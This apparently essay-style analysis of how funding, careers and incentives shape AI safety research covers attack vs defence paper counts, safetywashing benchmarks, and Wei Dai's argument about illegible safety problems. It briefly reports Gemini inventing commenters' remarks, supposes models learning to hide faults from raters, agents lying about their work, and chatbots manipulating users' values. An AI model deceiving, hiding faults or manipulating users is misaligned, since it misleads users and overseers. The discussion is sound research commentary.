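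Convenience, as well as profit, may explain such patterns. *Beyond supplements and surrogates* (2026) examines research on diet and prostate cancer and suggests that supplement trials are common partly because they are convenient. Researchers can give half the patients a placebo pill and measure something in the blood a few months later, but they can hardly disguise a new diet or make people follow it for ten years. Supplements are also easier to patent and sell, so both commercial and scientific convenience favor supplement trials.

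It is harder to tell whether sponsors change what academics study or choose academics who already study topics the sponsors favour. Canada legalised cannabis in October 2018, and the next month two universities announced professorships sponsored by cannabis companies. According to *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research*, the topics included the drug's medicinal potential and the genetics of plants suited to cold climates. The funding was clearly a response to the new legal market, but the professors might have chosen the same topics anyway. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* describes the wider evidence on universities as mixed and points out that interviews can miss influences that researchers do not notice. Looking only at direct sponsorship can also miss influence, because topics can spread from sponsored researchers to unsponsored colleagues.

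AI companies can support academics with grants, computing time or access to their models, so similar pressures are plausible. A company that sells companion chatbots might be more willing to fund a study of whether the chatbots comfort lonely people than one of whether users stop seeing their friends. But we can't infer from the food or tobacco industries which safety topics AI companies would favour. If the Carnegie Council is right that AI investors gain when the public worries about distant extinction, their sponsorship could favour some long-horizon problems.

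### What happens when funders tolerate failure

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, studied how funding terms affect scientists' work. They compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, with scientists who relied mainly on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder. At the time, HHMI appointed scientists for five years at a time, let them choose their projects and was lenient at the first review. Scientists it dropped still got some time to wind down. An ordinary NIH grant supports a specific project for three to five years, and a scientist whose project fails may struggle to renew it.

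HHMI picks unusually good scientists, so a simple comparison would make almost any terms of funding look successful. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared 73 HHMI scientists with nearly 400 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to prizewinners whose records made them plausible HHMI choices. They then compared how each group's output changed after the appointment date, so that a lasting difference in ability would not count as an effect of the funding.

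The HHMI scientists published about 39% more papers than the comparison would predict, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than any of their earlier work, allowing for the papers' age. We would expect more successes and more failures from people taking bigger risks. The keywords of their papers also suggested that they had moved into newer topics. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

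The matching can't rule out that HHMI's selectors saw ambition or promise that didn't show in a publication record. HHMI scientists also got money, freedom and prestige as well as a longer horizon, and the study can't separate the effects of these. A funder who copied only the five-year term might see a much smaller benefit.

The result suggests that researchers avoid risky work partly because of how funders treat failure. This may well be true in AI too, and the result supports proposals for long-term grants in AI safety. But the HHMI scientists could choose their own research directions, and an AI researcher with the same freedom might choose either a neglected safety problem or a promising way to make models more capable. Citations are also a poor measure of success on philosophical problems, because researchers can cite a paper for decades without agreeing on whether it is right.

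### The price of changing topic

Funders can offer money for work on a particular problem, and Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes. The NIH sometimes sets money aside for research on a topic it has chosen and invites applications. According to the American Council on Science and Health, Myers used data from 2002 to 2009 to measure how much of the language in a scientist's past abstracts also appeared in the NIH's description of what it wanted.

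Scientists mostly applied for funding on topics close to their existing work. If they will apply for a more distant topic only when much more money is available, the extra money shows roughly how much compensation they need to change topics. The estimate must also account for competition, because a larger fund attracts more applicants, which lowers each applicant's chance of winning.

Myers found that even a small change of direction takes a lot of money. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018), a funder had to offer four times as much, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation ("a qualitatively small difference"). The published article's abstract mentions only "a substantial amount of funding", so the $1 million figure is best treated as a rough indication.

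Myers also found that the scientists who pursued these targeted grants tended to be more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), he adds that he knows of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. Funders almost always expect new results for their money, so a scientist who needs two years to learn a new subject has to find another way to pay for that time.

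Some AI researchers can probably change topics more easily than biologists. A biologist may need new equipment, animals and trained staff, while someone who studies why models give false answers can often use the same code and computers to study why they deceive. Moving from machine learning to agent foundations or moral philosophy could be much harder, because most of the researcher's skills and reputation would not transfer. AI researchers may also have to turn down a very well-paid company job to work on something else, which Myers's NIH applicants were less likely to face.

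His estimate is for established scientists, who have the most to lose by switching topics. A new doctoral student has no laboratory to rebuild and little reputation in any topic, so a funder may find it cheaper to attract newcomers to a neglected problem than to persuade professors to switch. But the newcomers will need publications and jobs a few years later, when the money that attracted them may have run out.

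## Which safety problems academic careers reward

Suppose a new doctoral student is choosing between two thesis projects. One is to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The other is to find out whether AI agents that work together for months start covering up each other's mistakes. The project on agents may matter more, but it will probably be harder to build a career on.

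A student who studies jailbreaks can use an existing benchmark, a set of test questions with an agreed way to score the answers, and see within days whether a new method beats the old ones. A cover-up by an AI system that takes months to develop is much harder to score. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues found in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) that 170 of 210 AI safety benchmarks test for familiar risks, using prompts or other triggers that their designers chose in advance. Only two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. The student could design a new benchmark for cover-ups, but would have to get other researchers to agree on what counts as one. Researchers may never reach such agreement on a philosophical problem.

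Students also need money, and short-term grants can push them to keep publishing. A junior safety researcher who commented on John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) thought that almost all researchers at that stage have an incentive to grind out papers for too long. The commenter was much happier after stopping, and would have stopped sooner without short-term grants, which require visible progress. Another commenter wanted to free some newcomers from six-month grant deadlines and let them explore for one or two years, which is still less than the five years HHMI gave its biologists.

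The experiments may also cost too much. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a 2024 survey found that a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. That may be enough to test jailbreaks on small models, but not to run dozens of capable agents for months. A cheaper two-day version could miss the behaviour the student wants to study.

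Reviewers can easily compare a new jailbreak with earlier ones. Machine-learning reviewers might find the study of agents too much like organisational research, and a philosophy paper might do well in a philosophy journal without helping its author get a job in computer science. If the agents don't cover anything up, the student may have no paper, since negative results are hard to publish in most fields.

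Publications matter for jobs outside universities too. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed 150,000 computer scientists and found that papers at AI conferences predict a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to a university. A student who avoids topics that do well at these conferences may therefore have worse job prospects in both industry and academia. A tenured professor could take up the project on agents at less risk, but professors do much of their research with doctoral students, who will need jobs themselves.

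### Attacks and defences

AI security is the study of how to attack AI systems and how to protect them. If academic careers favour work that is quick to demonstrate, this field should produce more attacks than defences. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of the field by main contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences.

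| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers | Defence papers | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| All papers, including preprints and other venues | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |

The four leading security conferences all publish more attack papers than defence papers. Three of the leading machine-learning conferences publish slightly fewer attack papers than defence papers, with ratios of 0.82 at NeurIPS, 0.84 at ICML and 0.95 at ICLR. Computer-vision conferences, which also count as AI venues, publish far more attack papers, with 4.64 per defence paper at CVPR, for example.

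Zhang proposes several causes. One is that attackers can produce novel work more easily, because every new model gives them something new to break. Another is that reviewers apply different standards of evidence to attacks and defences. An attack can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to work on many models, against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system slow or much less capable. Even if a defence meets that standard, someone may break it the following year.

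Cost also matters. Researchers can copy a neural network by physically measuring the chip that runs it, using fairly accessible laboratory equipment. But protecting the network may require new hardware, which a university group cannot manufacture.

These explanations are plausible, but Zhang's counts don't prove them. Zhang didn't compare how often conferences accept attack and defence papers, so we can't tell whether reviewers reject defence papers more often or researchers simply write fewer of them. The difference between security and machine-learning conferences could come from researchers sending each kind of paper where they expect it to do well. Companies also keep many defences secret, which makes defence look rarer than it is. If a defence paper takes about a quarter more work than an attack paper, 518 defence papers take about as much work as 644 attack papers.

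The totals also depend heavily on which reviews Zhang included. One review, about attacks that don't require access to a model's inner workings, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, about certified robustness (a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input won't change a model's answer), cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. If we count a paper once for every review that cites it, the ratio is 1.40 attack papers per defence paper. It falls to 1.10 without the first review and rises to 1.92 without the second. Zhang also checked 21 other surveys, and the average ratio was 2.15 in the 15 that allowed a comparison, so the lean towards attacks probably isn't an accident of the first sample, though its size is much less certain.

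A field may also need to discover how systems fail before it can protect them. Zhang accepts this for newer areas but points out that the gap widened between 2017 and 2022, when some threats were already familiar. The gap narrows after 2022, but reviews take time to catch up with recent papers. Alternatively, good defences may already exist but there may be too few engineers to build them into real products, in which case more papers would help little.

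This study gives some support to the more general claim that academics publish more of what they can demonstrate quickly. It can't show that they neglect long-horizon problems, because neither attacks nor defences are especially distant or philosophical.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Benchmarks let researchers get results quickly, but a safety score can improve for reasons that have little to do with safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely scores on common safety benchmarks correlate with models' general ability.

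They began with 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, which they gave to 26 chat models. They put the results of each test on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and combined them into one score per model:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂.

Here z₁ is the model's result on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. The weights came from principal component analysis, a standard method, and were set to spread the models' scores out as much as possible. This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

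Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if both rankings put the models in the same order, −100% if one order is the reverse of the other, and around zero if they are unrelated. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model.

| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
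|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

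For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, so a company could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call passing off such gains as safety progress "safetywashing". They suggest that academics also have a reason to do this, because describing ordinary capability research as safety research can help them win grants. They don't measure how often this happens.

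Sometimes the problem is how a test is scored. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another answers with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, because the score also improves when a model is right more often. Among language models in the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

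A benchmark can still be useful despite a high correlation. More capable models may actually be better at avoiding misconceptions, which is good for their users. But in that case the problem will probably shrink as companies build better models, and safety researchers could do more good elsewhere. Ren and colleagues recommend working on problems that will persist or get worse, and conclude that much of alignment theory is a poor guide to finding them. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they tested only areas with established benchmarks, and much of the theory concerns behaviour that no benchmark yet measures.

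Later studies have found more mixed results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models differently. For ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, the rankings were more strongly related to capability than to each other, although more capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. One popular bias test asks, for example, whether a man or a woman is strong when the text says only that both go to the gym. A prejudiced model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on this test was more closely related to reasoning ability than to other measures of bias. Companies often publish this test's score as their only bias result for a new model.

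Safety benchmarks for AI agents raise similar problems. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark in which models judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. When the same answers were scored in two different ways, one set of scores had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge and the other 0.16. Their samples were small, and an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks among seven models disappeared when they looked at 18.

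Safety depends on more than capability, though. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than greater capability alone would predict. A good benchmark for such training could be very useful in directing research, but a student with a thesis to finish may choose whichever benchmark is easiest to improve on.

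### The streetlight argument

Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that researchers in his field drift towards problems they can make progress on, whether or not those problems must be solved for humanity to reach a safe outcome. He thinks most of the field is like the drunk in the old joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

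In his main explanation, which doesn't assume anyone is cynical, Alice and Bob both start out in alignment. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. She comes to understand why this is so hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves into policy. Bob works on debate between AI systems, produces some small but tangible results, and gets another grant. Funders can see that Bob is making progress, but they can't easily see whether it matters.

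Suppose 100 people start on hard safety problems, with a 10% chance each of a visible result in any year, and another 100 start on easier ones, with a 70% chance. Even if funders have no preference for easy problems, renewing grants each year only for people with results would leave, on average, one person on the hard problems and 49 on the easier ones after two years.

Wentworth adds that newcomers avoid a problem when they see no way to begin, then justify this afterwards, for example by saying that future AI systems will handle the hard part. He largely blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which he says attracts fairly typical science students when the core problems need roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. He also thinks a chief executive who wants to race towards powerful AI will favour whichever safety theory is most compatible with racing.

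A commenter with figures from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, replied that only about 20% of its recent participants were undergraduates and about half were working professionals. This weakens the claim about recruitment, but the story of Alice and Bob could still be right even if everyone in it had a doctorate. The fall in agent foundations' share of safety papers fits that story, but it would also fit if researchers had sensibly abandoned work that wasn't making progress.

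The best reply is that a field learns which problems matter by doing tractable work. Several commenters on *The Field of AI Alignment* made versions of this argument. One pointed out that the leading theorists disagree about what the hard problems are, so someone who refuses to be distracted may spend ten years on the wrong one. Experiments can correct such mistakes, whereas a long chain of abstract reasoning may be false without anything ever showing it. Another commenter called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" and thought that alignment researchers had waited far too long to start experimenting on real models.

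The history of AI offers some support for this. When OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019, many academics were unimpressed, and it was unclear whether its made-up news stories were a step towards general AI or just an amusement. Scaling up such models later proved to matter a great deal. One commenter thought mechanistic interpretability might be in a similar position now. Wentworth largely agreed about interpretability, and said it might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

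The disagreement is partly about time and partly about whether what researchers learn from today's models will still apply to much more capable ones. If it will, Bob is building knowledge that someone like Alice can use later; otherwise, his grants are paying for work that won't help with those models. Funders who judge both people by their output after six months can't tell which is the case. Wentworth's argument is a good reason to distrust visible progress as a measure of importance, but it describes how a field could go wrong, and he explicitly assumes that most alignment research has gone wrong in this way.

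### What industry offers researchers

Universities also compete with companies for the people who could do this research. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to American employment records for 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap five times as large as in 2001. Researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more.

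Companies are especially good at attracting people early in their careers. Schneier on Security's *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (2026) reports that, in a model based on nearly seven million papers, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry the following year as ten-year veterans whose work had average citations. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new AI doctorates go straight into industry. The professors and department chairs whom Fortune interviewed for *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) were divided on whether this amounts to a brain drain.

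Governments and non-profits also struggle to match these salaries. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives base pay of $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical staff at the European Union's AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. METR offers $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles. In the European offices of leading AI companies, senior technical experts can earn $241,000 to $422,000, not counting shares, and a few jobs pay more than $724,000.

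Researchers also move to companies to get more computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI found none from universities. Someone who wants to study how training changes the behaviour of the most capable models may have to work for a company that trains them. Some academics use free computing credits from companies instead. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of how funding shapes the use of AI in science, discloses that its researchers received credits from OpenAI.

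A researcher who leaves a university for a company's safety team may get more safety work done there, but projects are less likely to get done if the company would capture only a small share of their benefit. High salaries can also influence students long before they leave university. A student who hopes to join an AI company has good reason to study reinforcement learning and much less reason to study how an AI should act under moral uncertainty.

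### The freedom of universities

The case for academia is that a professor can choose a problem without asking whether the answer will help to sell a chatbot. A professor can also publish findings that embarrass a company. And most of the money doesn't come from industry. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) finds that public bodies and non-profits are still the main funders of AI research, and that the share of conference papers acknowledging direct industry funding fell after 2020. (Acknowledgements can miss other kinds of support, such as access to models.)

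Some useful safety research is also fairly cheap. Desai and colleagues, most of them at universities, showed that popular safety tests may not measure what companies use them to measure. Their work took about 1,050 hours of computing on H200 chips, which four chips could do in 11 days. It would take longer on the older chips many academics have, but it would still cost far less than training a leading model. Scarce computing power can even help, by pushing academics towards ideas that work on a small scale and that companies can later use on a larger one.

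Research on certified robustness suggests that academics will also do demanding theoretical work on safety. They can prove a theorem about robustness without much computing power, and reviewers can check the proof. Academic freedom may therefore help more with unprofitable but precise problems than with philosophical ones.

Counting only people who say they work on AI safety would miss much of what universities contribute. In a hypothetical example, if 10,000 academics in neighbouring fields were on average 2% as useful to long-horizon safety as a specialist, together they would contribute as much as 200 specialists, which could be more than the number of actual specialists. At 0.2%, they would contribute only as much as 20. Disagreements about academia's contribution are often about this percentage, which nobody has a good way to measure.

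Even a large academic contribution could leave gaps. If two lines of research are different ways of solving the same problem, academics can safely ignore one while they make progress on the other. But if a safe system needs both reliable behaviour and a sound way to handle moral uncertainty, extra work on reliability can't make up for a lack of work on moral uncertainty.

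## Problems that decision-makers do not see

Extra work on reliability could even do harm, if Wei Dai is right. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he argued in November 2025 that company leaders and policymakers will hold back an AI only because of open problems they can see. Solving a visible problem therefore removes a reason to wait, and an unsafe AI may come out sooner if hidden problems are still open.

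Dai is writing about existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. From that point of view, he thinks work on highly visible problems has low or even negative value, much like work on making AI more capable. He gives the highest priority to making hidden problems visible, since a solution to a problem that nobody recognises may never get into a released system. The argument occurred to him after he felt inexplicably bad about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on AI safety, even though he had long wanted more philosophers to do such work. Dai realised that he wanted philosophers to work on the problems other people couldn't see.

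### A toy case

Suppose a company's new AI insults its users, deletes their files and gives subtly bad moral advice. The company's leaders know about the insults and the deleted files but not about the moral advice. Researchers will fix the insults in year 3, the file deletion in year 5 and the moral advice in year 7. The leaders release the AI in year 5, when every problem they know of has been fixed, so users get bad moral advice for two years.

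| What changes | Release | Moral advice fixed | Years of unsafe use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 5 | Year 7 | 2 |
| Researchers fix the file deletion a year sooner | Year 4 | Year 7 | 3 |
| Researchers fix the moral advice two years sooner | Year 5 | Year 5 | 0 |
| The leaders learn about the bad moral advice | Year 7 | Year 7 | 0 |

Fixing the insults sooner changes nothing, because the leaders are still waiting for a fix to the file deletion. Each month sooner that researchers fix the file deletion adds a month of unsafe use, because the moral advice is still unfixed. Telling the leaders about the moral advice prevents as much unsafe use as fixing it two years sooner, but people then wait two more years for any good the AI does.

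Dai also concludes that direct work on a problem can go from useful to harmful once leaders understand the problem. Suppose the AI has another hidden problem: it slowly makes its users more callous, and researchers will fix this in year 9. Once the leaders know about the moral advice, they release the AI in year 7, and the unsafe period lasts two years. If researchers fix the moral advice in year 6 instead, the leaders release the AI then, and the unsafe period grows to three years. Dai wants researchers to change direction once leaders understand a problem, but Myers's work on NIH grants suggests that this would be expensive.

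Research on a visible problem can also delay a release by showing that the problem is still unsolved. One commenter gave the example of jailbreak research, which supports a more cautious policy if attacks keep succeeding and defences keep failing. If Dai's argument is right, the surplus of attack papers in AI security may be partly a good thing.

### Whether leaders wait

The toy case assumes that leaders wait until they know of no open problem, and several commenters doubted that they do. One pointed to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. About a week after Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another thought competition would lead companies to release an AI even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

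If the leaders will release the AI in year 4 whatever happens, fixing the file deletion in year 4 instead of year 5 saves people a year of deleted files. They get bad moral advice for three years either way. Telling the leaders about the moral advice helps only if it leads someone to fix that problem sooner.

We can combine the two cases. Let p be the probability that the leaders wait, v the harm from a year of deleted files and h the harm from a year of bad moral advice. If researchers fix the file deletion a year sooner, the expected harm changes by

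p × h − (1 − p) × v.

If there is a 25% chance that the leaders wait, the research reduces harm as long as a year of deleted files is more than a third as bad as a year of bad moral advice. If the chance is 75%, a year of deleted files must be more than three times as bad. So someone can accept Dai's reasoning and still work on visible problems if they think leaders are unlikely to wait.

Companies delayed or shelved some releases over safety concerns in 2026, but their caution may depend on their rivals. Lawfare quotes a leading AI company as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical reading of Anthropic's current safety policy, finds no test in the policy that a model must pass before release.

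Dai answered the objection by limiting his claim to safety problems that would hold up a release. For most companies, his examples are a chatbot that expresses a desire to cause human extinction and one that helps terrorists build biological weapons. For xAI, he thinks the most important such problem is probably "wokeness".

A safety problem can also delay a release because nobody would buy the product. RLHF removed such an obstacle by making language models helpful enough to sell. Dai, in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, makes a similar point about AI control, which aims to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Better control makes AI more profitable, so it speeds up the race even if no leader was holding back out of caution. The objection that leaders release AI anyway is therefore weakest for safety work that improves the product, which companies also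 have the most reason to fund.

### Whether AI can do philosophy

Dai's original post gave no examples of hidden problems because he thought most readers would not understand a good example or would dismiss it. Many people asked for examples anyway. Five days later he published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of problems he had tried to explain over the years.

One problem that decision-makers do not see is AI philosophical competence, meaning whether an AI can reason well about questions whose answers have no agreed test. Dai hopes that future AI advisers might explain the hidden problems to leaders. But many of these problems are philosophical, so the advisers would have to be good at philosophy.

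Dai illustrates the stakes with theories about the nature of morality. If moral realism is true, there are objective moral facts, and an AI that follows human values may be following mistaken ones. It would be better to build an AI that can find and follow the moral facts. But if there are no such facts, an AI designed to find them could be disastrous. According to another theory, noncognitivism, moral statements don't express beliefs that could be true or false, and Dai takes this to mean that people can't be wrong about their values. A developer who assumes this has no reason to make an AI help people think their values through. If people can be wrong, leaving out that help would be disastrous. Dai suspects that many alignment researchers unknowingly assume people can't be wrong about their values, just by leaving the question out of their designs.

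Customers can tell a company about many other kinds of mistake. If an AI writes a faulty program, the program crashes and the user complains. People can catch invented facts too. One participant in the discussion of Dai's argument asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to comment on it, and Gemini described a comment by Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped to develop RLHF. Christiano had not commented, as anyone could see by reading the discussion. (When the participant pointed this out, Gemini apologised and produced a new summary with invented comments by three other researchers.)

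Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to delete an AI that asks to be kept running. One version of a chatbot gives an elegant argument that it's fine. Another explains why nobody knows whether the AI is conscious, and stays unsure. If users prefer the elegant argument, RLHF will make later answers more like it. If that argument is wrong, it would cause no visible failure, and there is no record to check it against. The only sign of the mistake might be the suffering of an AI whose reports about itself nobody knows how to interpret. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, writes that solving AI welfare may depend on a good understanding of consciousness. He thinks it likely that at least one problem of this sort will remain unsolved unless AI development pauses, possibly for decades.

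Improving an AI's philosophical ability carries risks. In the discussion of *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a commenter pointed out that philosophers need to reason precisely, notice when they are confused and turn that confusion into useful questions, and that an AI that learned to do this would become more capable in general. Dai agreed this was a major risk and added two others. There may not be enough time to make AI much better at philosophy, and it is much easier to make an AI look better at philosophy than to improve it. He would rather stop AI development first and return to this work when people are smarter and know more about how philosophical reasoning works.

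Few philosophers seem to share Dai's pessimism. He is puzzled that those who publish estimates of existential risk from AI still put it at around 10%, when so many philosophical questions seem likely to stay open. They may have overlooked his argument, or they may think that people can get through the arrival of very capable AI without answering these questions first, as they have got through most other challenges.

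### Power and human values

Other problems on Dai's list could arise even if an AI did exactly what its users wanted. AI may give people new kinds of power, for example over a space colony or a vast virtual world. Dai worries that this power will corrupt their values, or reveal that their values were always dismaying. His list also includes distributional shift. In machine learning, this means that a system faces conditions unlike those it was trained in, and it may fail there. Similarly, human values developed among people with limited power over each other, and they may fail when that changes.

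The same thing could happen on a small scale. The owner of a small company needs her staff to cooperate, so when she proposes something cruel, somebody objects or resigns. Over ten years she replaces the staff with AI agents that do as she asks. She hears fewer objections every year and concludes that her judgement has improved. The company that sells her the agents sees a loyal customer who never complains. Ordinary product feedback measures whether customers get what they want, so it can't show that their wishes have become crueller.

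AI could also change people's values directly, and Dai lists both intentional and unintentional manipulation. A man whose chatbot gradually persuades him that his family is beneath him may give the chatbot five stars. His family would notice the change, but they aren't the customers. A researcher could look for such changes by interviewing users and their relatives before and after a year with the chatbot, but would still have to judge whether the new values were worse, and there is no agreed test for that.

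Human values may not have been very reliable to begin with. Dai thinks morality often results from status games, in which people compete for the approval of others, and that these games can amplify some random part of human values until the results are frightening. Dai suggests the subject gets little attention because hardly anyone wants to admit to holding a moral view for status, since admitting it would lower their status. If that is right, concern for reputation can discourage research even where money has no influence.

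These worries complicate the proposal to leave philosophical questions until later and rely on our ability to correct the AI. Its proposer acknowledged that somebody would have to decide when and how to correct the AI, and that public pressure could replace right answers with wrong ones. Another commenter thought this would just move the alignment problem from the AI to the institution that controls it. One suggestion was to set up 20 separate groups of philosophers, choose one at random and act on its conclusions only after 30 years. That might keep the philosophers honest, but an AI company seems unlikely to wait that long.

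### Hidden from whom, and for how long

Dai anticipated one objection and attributed it to Christiano: researchers may need to solve a visible problem before they can solve a hidden one. For example, they might learn how to align very capable systems by first aligning today's models. In the toy case, suppose that fixing the moral advice takes two years and that researchers can't start until they have fixed the file deletion. If they fix the file deletion in year 4, they can fix the moral advice in year 6. The unsafe period then stays at two years instead of growing to three. If the leaders were going to release the AI in year 4 anyway, the period shrinks from three years to two. Dai responded by asking whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

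John Wentworth, who made the streetlight argument, agrees with much of what Dai says but for a different reason. He worries mainly that progress on visible problems often makes the hidden ones worse, and less that it will make people overconfident. His main example is RLHF. (For example, a model could learn to hide a fault from its raters instead of losing it.) He distrusts arguments against doing something good because other people will respond badly. One reply was that the same distrust would excuse research on AI capabilities, which also relies on other people not to release the AI too soon. Wentworth's version is easier to test than Dai's because it doesn't require predicting what company leaders will do. Researchers can study whether a training method makes models better at hiding faults.

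A commenter called interstice doubted that Dai's argument was new, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already turned to public outreach to try to show everyone what people who worry about extinction already understand. So whether a problem is visible depends on who is looking. One reply was that even the institute concentrates too much on a single problem, a takeover by misaligned AI, and that after a breakthrough in alignment the public would see no further reason to hold AI back, though plenty of hidden problems would remain.

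Another commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* found the main idea in a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. Shlegeris imagines a company that is close to building transformative AI, has rivals not far behind and is handling alignment as intelligently as it can. He asks what technical research he could do now to improve the company's plans. The commenter thinks Shlegeris is looking for problems that companies can't see yet but will see before they release such an AI.

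If a scandal in year 4 of the toy case revealed the bad moral advice, the leaders would wait until year 7 without any persuasion. Researchers who fixed it in year 6 would then bring the release forward by a year without making it less safe, as long as no other hidden problem remained. The disagreement is therefore partly about which problems will become obvious on their own. Deception by AI agents may well become obvious, because someone will eventually catch an agent lying about its work. Bad philosophy and gradual changes in people's values are much less likely to produce an incident that everyone recognises.

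One commenter used Carlsmith's job to argue that work on a visible problem need not make dangerous AI arrive sooner. The job involved Anthropic's model spec, a document that sets out how the company wants its AI to behave. The commenter thought Anthropic would be extremely unlikely to delay a model over a mediocre spec, so without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon but with a worse spec. The commenter also thought the best time to work on a risk may be when it has just become visible, because researchers can then test their ideas on real models. Someone else pointed out that Carlsmith could explain hidden problems to his new colleagues.

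Some problems may be hard to see because they pose little danger. A commenter on Dai's list argued that the longer people know about a problem without anyone producing a clear story of how it could lead to catastrophe, the more likely it is to be harmless. Suppose a problem has a 50% chance of being dangerous and, if it is dangerous, each year of searching has a 20% chance of producing a clear story. After five years without one, the probability of danger falls to about 25%. If few people are looking and the yearly chance is 5%, it falls only to about 44%. The argument is therefore stronger against a problem that many people have studied hard than against a neglected one. The commenter suggested recording how much time people spend looking for such stories, which would help distinguish the two.

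### When seeing a problem is not enough

Another commenter had lost faith in getting leaders to understand things they don't profit from understanding. The commenter thought that even if someone solved the deepest questions about morality, companies wouldn't accept the answer. In the commenter's view, an AI that was really aligned with people's interests would already be refusing to put many of them out of work or fill the internet with junk, and no company could sell it.

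One commenter argued that the heads of AI companies would certainly accept a solution to the problem of losing control of AI, because they would die too. That could be right, since a loss of control would harm them personally, which gives them a strong reason to prevent it once they believe it could happen. But if a chatbot makes its users more callous, other people bear most of the harm, and the company may get almost none of the benefit of preventing it. Explaining that problem to the company's leaders might only teach them that ignoring it would do the company little harm.

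Even a leader who wants to slow down may not be able to. Investors can press for more speed or replace the chief executive, and rivals can overtake the company. The commenter who had lost faith in persuasion therefore wanted to spread power over AI more widely, so that more people would be free to do the right thing. Dai replied that a larger number of developers would still have to compete in markets. He added that if investors and markets stop worried leaders from slowing down, leaders with more concentrated power should be easier to convince. He thinks governments will have to override the market through regulation and international agreements. If so, government officials need to understand the hidden problems too.

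## How AI companies assign people, computing power and permission to publish

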